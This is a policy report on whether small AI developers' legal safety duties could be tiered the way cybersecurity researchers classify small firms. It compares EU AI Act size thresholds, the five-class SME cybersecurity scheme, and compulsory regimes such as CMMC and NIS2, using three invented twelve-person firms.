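# Tiered safety obligations for small AI developers: lessons and limits of cybersecurity classifications of small firms

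## Who are small AI developers, and what does it mean to tier their safety obligations?

Tiered safety obligations are legal duties that differ from one group of AI firms to another. For example, a legislature might require every company that sells an AI model to keep records of its tests, but require only some of them to hire an outside auditor. Deciding which group a firm belongs in is hardest for small firms. Thousands of them train, modify or build on AI models, and they often have little in common besides their size.

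Shojaifar and Järvinen (2021), in *Classifying SMEs for Approaching Cybersecurity Competence and Awareness*, objected that most work on small-firm cybersecurity treated these firms as a single type. They sorted the firms into five classes by security competence, each with its own programme of help. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, argued similarly that firms adapting other companies' AI models are too numerous and varied for one policy to fit all. This similarity suggests borrowing the classification method, so that a small AI firm's safety duties would depend on its class. Judging that idea requires knowing who these firms are and what counts as a duty.

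### How small is small?

EU law defines a micro, small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as a firm that has fewer than 250 staff and stays within a financial limit. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute, in its guide artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives this limit as €50 million in annual turnover or €43 million on the balance sheet. Within that group, a small firm has fewer than 50 staff and a financial limit of €10 million, and a microenterprise has fewer than 10 staff and a limit of €2 million.

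In July 2026 the EU added another category of company to the AI Act, its general law on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends several of the act's concessions to small mid-caps (SMCs). These firms are too large to count as SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and, according to the National Law Review, either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* explains that without this category, a growing company faces a "cliff-edge" at which its obligations suddenly multiply.

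The size limits are still changing. In November 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), Parliament approved a wider small mid-cap category for other EU laws, covering companies with fewer than 1,000 staff and turnover up to €200 million. The Council has yet to adopt it formally. The AI Act still refers to the 750-person definition, so a company of 900 people could soon be a small mid-cap under other EU laws but a large enterprise under the AI Act.

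These labels exclude few companies. EUbusiness counts 25.85 million companies in Europe, of which 24.2 million are microenterprises. SMEs make up about 99.8% of the total. Of the 43,420 large companies, around 38,000 qualify as small mid-caps (SMCs), which leaves some 5,400 firms, across every industry, outside both categories. An AI law that relaxed obligations for SMEs and SMCs would therefore relax them for nearly every company. That might be fine if almost all the danger came from the remaining 5,400, but that is a large assumption.

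### What small AI firms do

Headcount also leaves out what a firm does with AI, which matters more for safety. Some small firms train their own models. They could not afford to train a leading general-purpose model, but a narrow model for one scientific or industrial task can need much less computing power. *Code, Capital, and Clusters* (2026), a study of British AI firms, calls companies that develop core AI technology "dedicated" and those that add AI to existing products "diversified", and describes the difference as critical and under-analysed. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* counted 5,862 companies of the two kinds together, 58% more than a year earlier, and the share of microbusinesses rose by ten percentage points.

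A much larger group modifies models that someone else has trained. They usually start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of data. Williams and colleagues report measurements by Davidson and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

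Most of this activity passes through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face (2026) says it had grown to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Constellation Research, quoting the platform's August 2026 report, says 151,448 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing every day. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces numerous generations of derivatives across 1.86 million models, so a firm that downloads a model may well be changing something that strangers have already changed.

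A law that sorts enterprises by staff and turnover is poorly suited to the people who do this work, because they are often not ordinary companies. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the platform's download history and found a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, one of these intermediaries, a community account called lmstudio-community, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, came second with 9.6%. Models from users with no affiliation accounted for a third of downloads.

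Other firms build products on a large company's model without holding a copy of it. They use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model on the large company's servers. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's service for reaching OpenAI's models this way grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. They define a "downstream developer" as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model, including through elaborate prompting or "scaffolding" (programs that organise a model's work into steps). Many firms with API-based products would therefore count as downstream developers. A firm that uses a model unmodified would not, though the line between using a model and modifying it is blurry.

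Finally, there are deployers, which only use AI in their own work. About 16% of British businesses used at least one AI technology in early 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, and microbusinesses were less likely to do so than larger ones. The share is probably higher now. The law often gives deployers duties too. Obligations under the AI Act differ according to whether a company develops, procures or merely uses an AI system, as *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) explains. A single firm can do all of these with different systems, so *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) advises organisations to list their systems, and their role in each, before looking up their legal duties.

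### Three invented firms

Three imaginary companies will make the comparisons easier to follow. Each has 12 employees, a turnover below €10 million and no parent company, so EU law would class all three as small enterprises.

Firm A sells employers a tool that screens CVs. The tool sends each application to a large AI laboratory's model through an API and returns a ranked shortlist. Most of the staff work in sales, customer support and web development, and none of them has trained a model.

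Firm B fine-tunes an open-weight model to make it better at programming and publishes the result for anyone to download. It can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Nearly all of its staff are machine-learning engineers, and it has no lawyer.

Firm C trains a specialised biology model that predicts how changes to a protein alter its behaviour. The model needs only modest computing power. The staff are computational biologists, the intended customers are drug companies, and the firm hasn't yet decided whether to publish the model or keep it on its own servers.

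### Duties and help

A safety obligation is something a firm must do or face a penalty. Common obligations in AI include testing, documentation, security, incident reporting and limits on release. Firm B might have to test whether its modified model still refuses the dangerous requests that the original refused. Firm A would have to document how its tool ranks people and where it goes wrong, and tell a regulator if it discovered that the tool was marking down older applicants. Firm C would have to protect its model from theft, and could be barred from publishing it or allowed to give access only to customers it has vetted.

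A support measure is help that a firm is free to decline. The list on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes training, dedicated channels for questions, and free priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes for trying out a product under an authority's supervision. The same article of law can contain both support measures and obligations. Since July 2026, Article 4 of the AI Act has required firms to take measures to develop their staff's AI literacy, and has required the Commission and the member states to help them, SMEs in particular. A small firm may ignore the Commission's practical examples, but it breaks the rules if it does nothing about literacy.

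Some concessions fall between the two: they reduce paperwork and penalties but leave the required level of safety unchanged, at least formally. Under the amended act, SMEs and SMCs may use a simplified form for the technical documentation of a high-risk system. Their quality-management arrangements may be proportionate to their size, but the European Parliament and Council added that firms must in any event respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required". The maximum fine for a large company is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher; for an SME, it is whichever is lower. Tiering in the full sense goes further and gives different groups different duties.

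The distinction affects what AI law can borrow from cybersecurity. Shojaifar and Järvinen prescribe only support for their five classes, such as training, step-by-step instructions or an introduction to an expert. A firm put in the wrong class would get the wrong support. If a legislature used the same classes to assign legal duties, a mistake could exempt a dangerous firm from testing its model or burden a harmless one with paperwork. So a classification that works for choosing a training course may not be good enough for assigning legal duties.

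### Four ways to sort a firm

A law can sort firms by size, hazard, threat exposure or compliance capacity. Size is easy to check. Hazard is the combined likelihood and severity of the harm a firm's AI could do to other people. Threat exposure is how likely someone is to attack the firm or misuse its system, and who might do so. Compliance capacity is the money, staff, skill and outside help a firm can use to meet a duty.

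These criteria overlap in practice, and size is often used as a rough proxy for the other three. Small firms tend to lack compliance staff, and *Responsible AI in Business* points out that an SME often has no legal department. But large firms can be unready too. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* gives the example of a large financial-technology company with advanced technical skill but less formal documentation than a multinational bank. The three invented firms below show how much the other criteria can vary when size stays fixed. Their entries are rough judgements.

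| | Firm A (CV screening) | Firm B (published fine-tune) | Firm C (biology model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 12 staff | 12 staff | 12 staff |
| Hazard | Unfair rejections: fairly likely, serious for each applicant, possibly thousands of applicants | Varies with what users do; hard to undo after release | Help with a biological weapon: unlikely, but potentially catastrophic |
| Threat exposure | Applicants who game the tool; thieves who want personal data | Anyone who downloads the model | Few likely attackers, some of them perhaps highly skilled |
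| Compliance capacity | Little AI expertise; can draw on the large laboratory's tests and documents | Strong engineering; nobody who handles compliance | Strong science; few outside specialists to test the model |

The three firms are the same size. Firm C could cause the worst harm, but Firm A is the most likely to hurt somebody this year. Firm B is the most open to misuse because it can't see who its users are. It could also increase the hazard accidentally, since Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. Firm A has the least skill of its own but may find some duties the easiest to meet, because a much richer company has already done part of the work.

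### Two meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" causes much confusion when people carry ideas from cybersecurity to AI, because cybersecurity research uses it to describe firms, while AI policy usually uses it to describe models. In Shojaifar and Järvinen's scheme, a "capable SME" has expertise in computing and security and a written security policy, and the goal is to improve firms' capability. By contrast, Williams and colleagues list improving a model's capabilities as one of the two main ways a downstream developer can increase risk, the other being damage to the model's safety features.

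The proposal that duties should rise with capability is ambiguous, because "capability" can refer to the model or the firm. A firm with a powerful model and no safety skills would have heavy duties under the first reading and light duties under the second. In this report, "model capability" means only what an AI model can do, "competence" means a firm's skill and knowledge, and "compliance capacity" means that competence together with money, staff and outside help.

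For firms like A, the AI Act bases duties mainly on hazard. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that builds on a general-purpose model has duties that depend on the intended use of its own product, whether or not the underlying model is among the most powerful. The cybersecurity classifications are based mainly on competence, and concessions to SMEs are based on size. For three firms of 12 people, these approaches could lead to three different sets of rules. Should their duties depend on their size, their competence or the harm they could do?

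## How do cybersecurity researchers sort small firms, and what do they prescribe for each class?

Shojaifar and Järvinen classify small firms by competence rather than by size or harm. Their five classes depend on what people in a firm know and whom they can call on. They based the classes on experience rather than a survey, having worked for several years with small firms in six EU countries on two projects that designed security tools for such firms. Other researchers have sorted small firms by their role in the digital economy, by their use of technology or by how much security work their staff can take on.

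### Six factors and five classes

Shojaifar and Järvinen assess a firm on six factors:

- **Security business:** whether the firm sells cybersecurity products or services.
- **Expertise:** whether the firm has security experts of its own, relies on a chief information security officer (CISO) inside or outside the firm, or has neither.
- **IT skill:** whether staff are competent users of IT or have technical support to draw on.
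- **Threat awareness:** whether staff and the chief executive know about the threats and see why protection matters.
- **Good practice:** whether they know what a firm like theirs ought to do. The main sign is a written security policy, which can be complete, partial or missing.
- **Awareness of change:** whether the person in charge realises that defences go out of date. Someone who does will plan regular reviews. Someone who doesn't may adopt a few security practices and stop there, or never start.

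Each class has one value for each factor.

| Class | Security business | Expertise | IT skill | Threat awareness | Good practice | Awareness of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | No | None | None | None | None | None |
| Unskilled | No | None | Yes | Partial | Partial | Adopts practices |
| Expert-connected | No | Internal or external CISO | Yes | Yes | Partial | Adopts practices |
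| Capable | No | Expert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Improves continuously |
| Provider | Yes | Expert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Improves continuously |

Abandoned firms get the most help, starting with persuasion, because their managers often have false beliefs about how exposed the firms are. The firms then get basic IT lessons (how to install, configure and remove software), information about the most important threats, and an introduction to a security expert and to similar firms that are improving their own security.

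Unskilled firms already accept that security matters, so they don't need persuading. They get staff training, step-by-step instructions for setting up and maintaining controls (specific safeguards, such as backups or password rules), and the same introductions. Expert-connected firms need help finding and filling their remaining gaps, which depend on their line of business. Capable and provider firms need news of incidents and new threats, and help adapting their protection. Because these two classes get the same prescription, there are only four programmes of help for the five classes.

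Much of the paper is about how to reach these firms. Abandoned and unskilled firms are unlikely to read security news, so Shojaifar and Järvinen suggest approaching them through trade newsletters, industry events, other small firms, or people they already trust, such as their accountants. They also argue that the classes' needs overlap so little that a supplier of security help must choose which class to address first. Even coarse classes can be useful for this, because suppliers often have to decide what advice to give before meeting any of the firms, as when writing a web page for hairdressers.

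### Classifying a hair and beauty firm

One of the five firms that Shojaifar interviewed was a micro-enterprise in hair and beauty. Its classification shows how the method works in practice.

The firm doesn't sell security. Its owner had no security expertise and didn't know whom to contact after an incident, so the value for expertise is "none". She had no IT expertise either, and the paper mentions no technical support. She didn't know what phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) could do to her business or her customers' data, so the value for threat awareness is "none".

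That leaves good practice and awareness of change. The paper doesn't report whether the owner had a written policy or ever reviewed her defences. It is a reasonable guess that she did neither, which would make the firm match the "abandoned" row exactly. She would then get persuasion, basic training and an introduction to an expert.

Guesses of this kind are part of the design. Shojaifar and Järvinen cite psychological research on concepts, according to which people classify a thing by the features they can see and then infer the features they can't. This works only if the features tend to occur together, but the paper calls the six factors "mutually independent". It probably means that each factor measures something different, because if the factors were statistically independent, the owner's ignorance of phishing would be no evidence about whether she had a policy. Yet the expertise and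 IT-skill factors overlap, since a firm can satisfy both by hiring an outside contractor.

The owner was more positive about her firm's security. "I rank rather high my company security level," she told Shojaifar, and she named no specific need. The paper concludes that she had the lowest level of self-efficacy, or belief in one's own ability to do something. That seems an odd reading of the interview, since she was fairly confident despite knowing little. A questionnaire that asked managers to grade their own security could therefore have placed this firm near the top.

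The other interviews gave one example of each remaining class. Even a small IT company fell into the second-lowest class, unskilled. It had a partial password policy but couldn't find the resources to manage its security. The expert-connected firm was a health care micro-enterprise whose contractors ran its hardware and network, and it wanted training on cloud services. A medium-sized maker of electronic voting technology counted as capable because it had a security department and asked for material on advanced controls such as hardware encryption. The provider was a small security company that reviewed its policy two or three times a year.

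### Do the classes form a ladder?

Shojaifar and Järvinen say their framework isn't a maturity model, in which firms move up through levels. In their view, no class is more secure or more vulnerable than another, and firms need not pass through the classes in order. For example, an unskilled firm could become expert-connected by hiring a CISO, and an abandoned firm could do so by signing up with a security provider.

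The table still looks like a ladder. From top to bottom, the value in each column either stays the same or improves. Capable and provider firms differ only in whether they sell security, but every other step involves more knowledge, more expertise or better habits. An abandoned firm can skip the unskilled class, but that doesn't change the order of the classes.

The denial makes sense if the classes rank firms by competence rather than security. A firm's security depends on its attackers as well as its defences, and none of the six factors covers what the firm has that is worth stealing or who might want it. The voting-technology firm has a security department, but it could easily be in more danger than the hair and beauty firm, because an election is a much more tempting target than a list of appointments. So Shojaifar and Järvinen are right that the classes don't show which firms are safe.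 The classes do show which firms know more, and readers could easily mistake that for being safer.

### Firms that fit no class

The classification describes five of the 324 combinations of values that the table allows. Two of the factors (security business and IT skill) have two possible values each, and the other four have three (2² × 3⁴ = 324).

Many of the other 319 are probably rare, and some barely make sense, such as a security expert who is unaware of threats. But ordinary firms can also fit none of the five rows. A web-design studio may have excellent IT skills but no interest in security. A company founded by three former members of a bank's security team may have plenty of expertise but no written policy. A dental practice may pay a good contractor to look after its systems while the dentists would easily fall for a phishing email.

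Shojaifar and Järvinen give no rule for these firms, though one of their examples suggests one. When an abandoned firm signs up with a security provider, they move it to the expert-connected class. At that point the firm has an expert and perhaps some technical support, but its staff know no more about threats than before and it still has no policy, so it matches none of the rows. They apparently give the connection to an expert more weight than everything else.

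Rules built on this basis could place every firm, but some of the results would be silly. A firm that sells security would be a provider. Among the rest, a firm with its own experts and a complete policy would be capable, any other firm with access to an expert would be expert-connected, and any remaining firm with some threat awareness or a partial policy would be unskilled. All others would be abandoned. The web-design studio would fall into this last class and be taught how to install software.

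The alternative is to drop the classes and prescribe a measure for each thing a firm lacks. The studio would then get persuasion and security training but no IT lessons. This seems better for any firm already assessed. However, it requires assessing every firm, and the classes are meant to save some of that work.

### Sorting by role, technology and effort

The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents about 20,000 digital firms, proposed four categories in a 2020 position paper. Shojaifar and Järvinen summarise them as follows. "Digital enablers" develop and provide security solutions. "Digitally based" firms do other work but couldn't stay in business without digital technology and the enablers' products. "Digitally dependent" firms, the largest category, are ordinary IT users that need simple, practical help. "Start-ups" are busy developing their business and give security a low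 priority.

The last category, start-ups, is confusing. *Adaptable Security Maturity Assessment and Standardization for Digital SMEs* (Yigit Ozkan and Spruit, 2022) explains that it covers firms that neglect security or know little about it, whatever their stage of operation. Because the other three categories describe what a firm does rather than its attitude to security, a firm can belong to two categories. The hair and beauty firm, for example, is digitally dependent because it is an ordinary user of IT, and a start-up because its owner is unaware of the threats. The Alliance's scheme also has no clear place for a firm that is good at security but doesn't sell it.

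In *Not All SMEs Are the Same*, Jennex, Babb and colleagues (2025) sort small and micro firms by how they use information technology. They analysed 40 cybersecurity audits and defined five levels of use: Basic, Minimal, Competitive, Integrated and Strategic. Each level has its own risks, threats, controls and required knowledge. They cite Shojaifar and Järvinen but, unlike them, openly call their scheme a maturity model and offer it as a roadmap for improving security.

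Audits are a firmer basis than the recollections of tool designers, and a firm's use of technology partly indicates what it has to lose, which the six competence factors leave out. But heavier use of technology doesn't measure security maturity well. A shop that moves its bookings, payments and customer records online in one weekend advances several steps in its use of IT and has much more to protect, though its staff know no more about security than before.

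Parkin, Fielder and Ashby (2016), in *Pragmatic Security*, started from the burden that security places on staff. Besides costing money, a control can lower morale, slow down systems and require people to retrain. If a firm lacks the skill to operate the control properly, data may leak anyway. They therefore modelled an "Available Responsibility Budget", which treats the security work that a firm's staff can take on as limited.

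A made-up example shows why such a budget matters. Suppose the staff of a small shop can spare ten units of effort. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, takes three units. Managing who has access to which files takes four, anti-malware software takes two, and a system that monitors the network takes eight. The shop could put the first three controls in place with nine units. If it chose the monitoring system, which may look like the best single control, it would have enough effort left only for the anti-malware software.

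Parkin and colleagues simulated this trade-off for archetypes, or typical firms, that differed in size, complexity and use of IT. They matched each archetype with simple combinations of basic controls from Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme. In the simulations, many of the firms could readily adopt two-factor authentication to protect their core assets. Correct access privileges and anti-malware software came next. Suppliers of services and technology were also important, because they can make controls easier for small firms to use.

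These results come from a model, so they depend on the researchers' assumptions about effort and protection. The researchers set out to match controls to different types of firm, but they ended up recommending the same first control to many of them.

### How good is the evidence?

A classification meant to guide help for small firms could fail in four ways. The classes might not correspond to real groups of firms. People might be unable to assign firms to them reliably. Help matched to a firm's class might work no better than general advice, and even good help might not reduce the number of security incidents.

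The five interviews in 2021 are weak evidence on all four. Shojaifar and Järvinen interviewed one firm per class, all of them partners in the research project, and selected them for availability and level of competence. Such interviews can illustrate the classes but can't show how many firms fall between them. Shojaifar and Järvinen present them as early validation and call for a survey of a broader sample.

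*Analysis of cybersecurity practices in a developing country* (Arce, Arroyo and Martínez, 2026) offers better evidence on whether classes exist. It reports a survey of 66 Costa Rican firms, 46 of them SMEs. In late 2024, a manager at each firm scored the firm from zero to four on 15 practices, such as having a plan for responding to incidents. The researchers then used k-means clustering, which groups firms with similar scores, and found 20 "leaders", 31 "developers" and 15 "laggards".

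The leaders had the highest average on every one of the 15 practices and the laggards had the lowest. From leaders to laggards, the three groups averaged 3.95, 2.61 and 0.40 for response plans, and 3.55, 2.39 and 0.07 for regular vulnerability tests. No group was strong on policies and weak on training, or the reverse. This suggests that the parts of security competence mostly rise together, so mixed firms may be less common than the figure of 324 implies. The groups also look much more like ranked levels than unranked types.

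The clustering doesn't show that the levels are real. K-means divides firms into as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the firms are spread evenly from worst to best. Arce and colleagues chose three groups because a standard index was highest for that number. But the index only compares one number of groups with another, so it can't show whether natural groups exist. Sixty-six firms are also too few to rule out small, unusual types. And the managers gave the scores themselves, which is worrying after the case of the hair and beauty firm.

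In the same survey, leaders averaged 674 employees, developers 335 and laggards 72. Arce and colleagues write that smaller firms tend to be laggards, but that is too strong as a description of SMEs. The sample had 46 SMEs and only 15 laggards, so at least 31 SMEs, about two-thirds, were developers or leaders.

According to their regression, a firm with 50% more employees is about two percentage points more likely to be a leader. Extending that estimate from 10 employees to 250 gives a difference of roughly 16 points. Firms with a formal digital strategy are 27 points more likely to be leaders, although this estimate is very imprecise. Shojaifar and Järvinen report that an older survey, Lee and Larsen (2009), found no significant effect of firm size on whether small firms adopted anti-malware software. So a small firm's headcount is probably a poor guide to its competence.

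Two assessors could easily test whether people assign firms to classes reliably by classifying the same 50 firms separately and counting how often they agree. Neither Shojaifar and Järvinen nor Arce and colleagues report such a test.

Yigit Ozkan and Spruit let firms classify themselves. They built a web tool in which a manager picks one of the Digital SME Alliance's categories and then sees recommended controls. In seven sessions with six SMEs, participants rated the tool an average of 4.29 out of 5 for usefulness, 4.14 for ease of use and 3.62 for their intention to use it. The firms came from two EU projects on small-business security, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most.

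None of the six was a "start-up" in the Alliance's sense. This is a serious gap, because that category is the hardest to assign by self-selection. Few managers would probably tick a box for firms that neglect security. Yigit Ozkan and Spruit presume that a risk analysis of the individual firm would identify more suitable controls, and they offer the categories only as a quick start.

The ideal test of whether matched help works better than general advice would be an experiment that gave half of a few hundred abandoned firms the prescribed programme and the other half a good general leaflet, then compared the results. None of these studies included such an experiment. The 2021 interviews give a little indirect support for matched help, since the capable firm and the provider both asked for the kind of news and updates that the framework prescribes. But the owner of the hair and beauty firm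 asked for nothing, so the prescription for the class that supposedly needs the most help rests entirely on the researchers' judgement.

Some evidence also suggests that small firms need much the same safeguards. Lill, Sauerwein and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Readiness Among SME*, asked 30 firms in Austria and Germany about 12 controls. The firms' progress varied widely. They had fully implemented the control in 27.8% of the answers and had done little or nothing in 29.7%. Yet only 0.8% of the answers, about three out of 360, described a control as "not required".

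This result calls for some caution, because the firms had volunteered for a security workshop and the questions were broad. Almost anyone would agree, for example, that a business needs backups. But the result fits well with the simulations by Parkin and colleagues, in which two-factor authentication suited many kinds of firm. Perhaps most small firms need the same core safeguards and differ mainly in the help they need to put them in place. If so, the case for classes is stronger for choosing how to teach and persuade firms than for choosing which safeguards to prescribe. Most of the prescriptions for the five classes concern teaching and persuasion.

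The GEIGER project, which funded Shojaifar and Järvinen's work, was the natural place for a larger test. The €4 million EU project had 17 partners, according to FHNW's *GEIGER Review Report* (2023), and built a tool that shows small firms their level of cyber risk and recommends ways to lower it. Shojaifar and Järvinen had suggested that GEIGER could specialise in one class of firm first and then extend its services to the others.

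GEIGER ended up dividing its training by the trainees' occupations rather than by the firms' competence, so its pilots couldn't show whether the five classes work. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published on CORDIS, the EU's website for research results, describes courses for apprentices in Switzerland, accountants in the Netherlands, and owners of small businesses and start-ups in Romania. Training accountants fits the advice to reach firms through people they trust. Shojaifar's later dissertation, *Volitional Cybersecurity* (2023), addresses the related question of why small firms adopt security measures and keep using them.

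GEIGER's published results also don't show whether incidents fell. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, reports that 398 people became certified "Cybersecurity Defenders" and that over 2,500 micro and small firms benefited from the training. FHNW adds that the EU's reviewers praised the software, the publications and the training. The CORDIS report states that GEIGER "significantly reduces the risk" from owners' lack of knowledge, but it gives no figures on incidents before and after. The training may well have prevented attacks, but counts of certificates and firms reached are evidence only of effort.

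Incidents are hard to count because small firms often don't report attacks, and the least competent firms presumably notice the fewest. A good training course could therefore raise the number of recorded incidents while making firms safer. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a measure that doesn't rely on firms' own reports, such as how many employees click on a simulated phishing message before and after the course.

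Weak evidence is common in this field. For *Unaware, unfunded, untrained and unsupported*, Rombaldo Junior, Becker and Johnson reviewed research on small-firm cybersecurity published between 2017 and 2024. They narrowed 1,090 studies to 132 relevant ones and found only six with quantitative data. Dozens of papers repeated the claim that attacks on SMEs are rising without new evidence. The papers also had no common definition of an SME, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Comprehensive Review of Information Security Research regarding SMEs and Future Directions* (Lill, Sauerwein and colleagues, 2025), which covers 112 scientific publications, also describes open gaps.

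### Help that a firm can refuse

Like Shojaifar and Järvinen's programmes, the other schemes offer only support measures. The controls shown in Yigit Ozkan and Spruit's tool and the steps on Jennex and colleagues' roadmap are recommendations. The owner of the hair and beauty firm, who thought her security was already good, could have turned down everything prescribed for her.

It isn't obvious how to turn the prescriptions for the five classes into legal duties. A legislature could order the owner to take a course, and the threat of a fine might replace the persuasion. But most of the measures are things somebody else should do for the firm: teach its staff, write instructions, introduce an expert or send news of the latest attacks. If these became law as they stand, the duties would fall mainly on the people who provide the help.

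## When cybersecurity rules become compulsory, what decides how much a small firm must do?

Compulsory cybersecurity schemes mostly sort firms by what is at stake in the data they hold, the services they run or the products they sell. Some also use size. None of the four major schemes below puts a firm in a lower tier because its staff know little about security, the trait on which Shojaifar and Järvinen base their five classes. The concessions small firms get mostly change the paperwork, the checking or the timetable.

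CMMC (Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification) applies to companies that supply the US military. Businesses that take card payments must follow PCI DSS (the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard) under their contracts with banks rather than under legislation. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and digital infrastructure, while its Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. Two voluntary schemes are useful for comparison: the CIS Controls, a list of safeguards from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, and Cyber Essentials, a British certificate.

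| Scheme | What sorts firms | Controls in each tier | Who checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | Sensitivity of the information in a contract | 15, 110 or 134 | The firm, an outside assessor or the Pentagon, depending on the level | Self-assessment in force; move to routine outside assessment suspended |
| PCI DSS | How the firm handles card data | From about 30 questions to about 250 | The firm itself; an assessor for the largest merchants | In force |
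| NIS2 | Sector and size, with exceptions | Ten areas of security for every covered firm | National authorities | In force; amendments proposed in January 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Type of product | 13 product requirements and 8 on handling vulnerabilities, for all | The maker; an outside body for some riskier products | Reporting duties from September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |
| CIS Controls | Risk and resources | 56, 130 or 153 | Nobody, unless a customer or insurer asks | Voluntary |
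| Cyber Essentials | Nothing | Five controls for all | An outside certifier | Voluntary, except for some government contracts |

### One firm, two levels

Under CMMC, the officials who need the product or service choose the level based on how sensitive the contract's information is. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes three levels. Level 1 is for unpublished but fairly routine information about a contract. Level 2 is for "controlled unclassified information", such as technical data that isn't secret but that the law still protects. Level 3 is for the most critical controlled unclassified information, and adds 24 requirements to defend against skilled and persistent attackers.

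Suppose Firm C, the invented biology company with 12 staff, did research for the Pentagon. If it handled only routine contract information, it would have to meet 15 security requirements. If its next contract involved controlled technical data, it would have to meet 110, though its staff would know no more about security than before. A manufacturer with 12,000 staff and the same kind of data would have to meet the same 110.

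Under CMMC, a firm can stay at Level 1 for as long as its contracts involve nothing more sensitive. Despite its name, CMMC isn't really a maturity model, because a Level 1 firm isn't expected to climb to Level 2 as it improves.

The 15 and 110 requirements date from 2016, before CMMC existed. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently meeting the rules for controlled information, and CMMC was meant to fix this by adding checks. Under the programme rule in the Federal Register (2024), officials can't award a contract that includes CMMC requirements to a firm without a current passing assessment.

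The information a firm handles also determines who assesses it. Level 1 firms assess themselves every year. At Level 2, some firms assess themselves every three years, but those with defence-related information need an accredited outside assessor. Pentagon assessors handle Level 3. Firms at every level must affirm each year that they still comply.

Firms can get extra time to comply, but the final set of controls stays the same. At Level 2, a firm that scores at least 80% and has no disqualifying gaps can receive a conditional status and must then close the remaining gaps within 180 days. The Pentagon also introduced the scheme in phases over three years, which it said would limit the financial impact on industry, "especially small entities" (quoted in Friedman, 2025, *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements*).

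### What compliance costs a small contractor

For a small firm that needs an outside assessment at Level 2, official cost estimates range from about $105,000 to almost $600,000, largely because they include different costs.

The Pentagon's cost estimates cover the assessment and the affirmations. According to GAO, they range from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. Before the rule was final, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon expected a Level 1 self-assessment to cost a small firm nearly $6,000 and a larger one about $4,000. The small firm presumably pays more because it has to buy in expertise. The estimates exclude the controls themselves, on the grounds that contractors should already have paid for them. That is reasonable for measuring what CMMC added, but it understates the cost to a firm that has yet to install the controls.

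Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, put the first-year cost of closing security gaps at $148,200 for a small contractor and $543,400 for a larger one. An outside assessment costs roughly another $105,000. At those prices, a firm of 12 people would spend about $12,350 per employee to close its security gaps, while one of 2,000 people would spend about $270. The real difference in spending per employee is probably smaller, because American definitions of a small business can include firms with hundreds of employees, and a firm of 12 should have fewer computers to secure than they do.

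The highest estimates come from the Small Business Administration, the US agency that supports small firms. SBA (2026) puts the total cost at up to about $593,800 for a firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. These look like high-end figures from an agency that wanted the rules relaxed. Even so, they imply that letting a firm assess itself would save it only about a third of the total.

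Assessors were also scarce. SBA says over 120,000 small firms would have had to seek compliance through a system with only about 100 approved assessors. That comparison exaggerates the shortage, since some of those firms could have assessed themselves. But GAO counted only 92 authorised assessment organisations in December 2025, and found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage.

The Pentagon also offers free help, though few firms seem to use it. About 150,000 of the Pentagon's 200,000 suppliers are small businesses, according to GAO. Project Spectrum, which gives small and medium-sized companies training and advice, had 21,535 participants in July 2025. A program that pairs inexperienced contractors with experienced ones had 65 pairs.

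### The Pentagon suspends the checks

The contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) took effect in November 2025. Its second phase, due a year later, would have made outside assessments a routine condition of many contracts, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Pentagon blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. It left the 110 requirements in force and said self-assessments and selected government assessments would continue.

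Removing the outside check may increase a firm's legal risk. Fuentes and colleagues point out that an executive who signs a false affirmation can no longer cite an independent assessment. Under the False Claims Act, a firm that makes a false statement to the government with "reckless disregard" for the truth can owe triple damages. One contractor paid $4.6 million to settle a case about inflated security scores.

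*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon received over 1,100 responses to its review. More than half favoured the pause, according to the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who said CMMC had hit smaller businesses "inappropriately hard". The respondents chose to write in, so they may not represent contractors in general. Arrington, one of Davies's predecessors, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

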